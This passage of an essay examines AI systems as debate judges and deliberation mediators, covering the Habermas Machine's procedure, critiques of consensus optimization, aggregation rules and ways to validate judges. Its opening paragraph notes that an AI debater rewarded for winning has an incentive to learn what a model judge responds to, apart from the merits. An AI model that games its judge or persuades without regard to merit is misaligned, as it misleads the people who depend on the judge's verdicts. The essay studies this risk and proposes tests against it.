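Judges may also reward persuasive skill that has nothing to do with the merits of a case. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a canvasser and a machine get such different results for the same cause, an argument's success with an audience depends heavily on who composes it. A model judge is also an audience, and although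 it may not respond to skill as people do, a debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to learn what it responds to.

In a simpler procedure, several agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer. Zaghouani reports that in another benchmark, DeliberationBench, this procedure outperformed the best form of deliberation among models by a factor of six, at a lower cost. However, it makes the judge more important, because the agents do not examine one another's answers.

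A designer can detect some faults in a judge without knowing which side is right. The judge should reach the same verdict when the two speeches swap order, when another model paraphrases them, or when someone adds a paragraph that only repeats earlier points. It should also penalize the same flaw equally on both sides. For example, a designer could insert a similar circular step into arguments for and against assisted dying, and check whether both lose about the same number of points. A judge that fails such tests is unreliable, but one that passes may still consistently rank the values wrongly.

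### Predicting what people will endorse

The Habermas Machine replaces the judge's opinion with a prediction of the participants' opinions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a mediator for small groups of people who disagree about a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Despite its name, it does not simulate a discourse. It works as follows:

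1. Each participant writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as in an election, using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs.
5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
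6. The machine drafts and ranks revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the participants rank the leading ones again.
7. They finally choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. According to Zaghouani, the evaluations had more than 5,700 participants, and over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterward. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also found this convergence on some topics in a demographically representative UK sample. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

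The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight, so they did not simply reflect the majority view. Real participants also made the final decision, which comes closer than any debate between role-playing agents to meeting Habermas's demand that people say yes or no for themselves.

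But the reward model predicts endorsement, and people can endorse a statement for reasons other than its quality. All five parties to the water dispute would probably endorse the sentence "Cuts should be fair and should protect everyone's basic needs," because it leaves open whether older claims deserve priority. The participants also give their reasons to the machine and not to one another, so the upstream farmer may accept the final statement without having to answer the widow.

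Zaghouani summarizes related objections that two critics raised in 2025. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus can conflict with communicative autonomy, people's freedom to work out their views together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought that people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion, and he did not want deliberation arranged to produce consensus. Like Hammond's criticism of staged assemblies, this objection fits Habermas's political theory better than his moral theory, in which participants do aim to agree. But even in the moral theory, they are supposed to reach agreement by convincing one another, not through a program that searches for wording they will all accept.

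Palomo Hernández, in a separate work, examines the norms hidden in the design. What the system maximizes, which data it learns from and how it combines rankings all reflect some view of what deliberation is for. Suppose the machine has two drafts of a statement on water, and five participants would rate them as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Orchard grower | Children's advocate | Widow |
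|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Draft A has the higher average and wins the ranked vote by four to one. But draft B wins under a rule inspired by Rawls, which considers only the least satisfied person. Principle U also favors draft B if a rating of 2 means that the widow could not accept the consequences of draft A. The opinions and predictions are the same under every rule, so the designer cannot use them to decide which rule to use.

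The developers had tried both averaging and the Rawlsian rule in an earlier system. In a later discussion of the machine, they treat the choice as an advantage, because the rule for combining rankings is explicit and people can change it to give minorities more weight. They prefer rankings to ratings partly because participants could exaggerate their ratings to gain influence. They also warn that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express their views, a problem no voting rule fully solves. A downstream farmer who writes badly would then have an equal vote, but the machine would often cast it for the wrong draft.

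Zaghouani proposes ways for participants to contest how the machine uses their contributions. The system would link each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it, and test each link by removing an opinion and regenerating the clause. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would take effect until people ratified it. To choose between drafts, the program would weigh how likely people are to endorse each one, how much of the group it covers, how well it reflects minority views, and which important criticisms it leaves out. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for these weights before the deliberation begins. The proposal is untested. It also moves part of the dispute to an earlier meeting, where the upstream farmer already knows that he would do better if minority views counted for little.

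### Judging with and without an answer key

An experimenter can measure how good any of these substitutes is when the question has a checkable answer. For example, he can give a judge 1,000 debates about arithmetic and count how often it sides with the agent that was right. If it does so 95 percent of the time, he has a reason to trust it on similar problems whose answers he does not know. A judge that often accepts confident nonsense will score lower. Choi and colleagues could conclude that debate added little to voting only because their tests came with the correct answers.

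Suppose he wants to validate a judge for debates about assisted dying. He could ask a panel of ethicists to mark the better argument in each of 1,000 debates and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. The panel's marks depend on who sits on it. A judge that matches a panel from the religious hospital 95 percent of the time might match one from the patients' association only half the time. Both figures measure how well the judge predicts a panel, and to choose a panel he needs a view about which one judges such arguments well. Lukes's dilemma arises again, with the panel in place of the idealized participants.

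A larger, more varied panel avoids the most obvious bias and makes sense for predicting public opinion, but it still treats the most common judgment as the correct one. A panel of Athenian citizens in Socrates' time would have marked arguments against slavery as weak, and a judge that always agreed with them would have passed the test.

Much of a moral debate can still be checked, including claims about pressure on patients and charges of circular reasoning. An experimenter can therefore validate a judge on the factual and logical parts of a debate separately, if the judge reports on each part instead of giving a single score. CHAL's adjudicator comes close to this when it explains which step of an argument fails, but the program then reduces the explanation to a number and adds an ethics score to it.

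For the part that remains, a designer could run the adjudicator under several ethical systems and a range of weights, then report which verdicts hold under all of them, as Bench-Capon does with rankings of values. A challenge that exposes an invented study should succeed under every setting that gives logic any weight. Under a setting that scores only ethics, as in some of the debates about free will, even that challenge might go unresolved, which is a good reason to exclude such settings.
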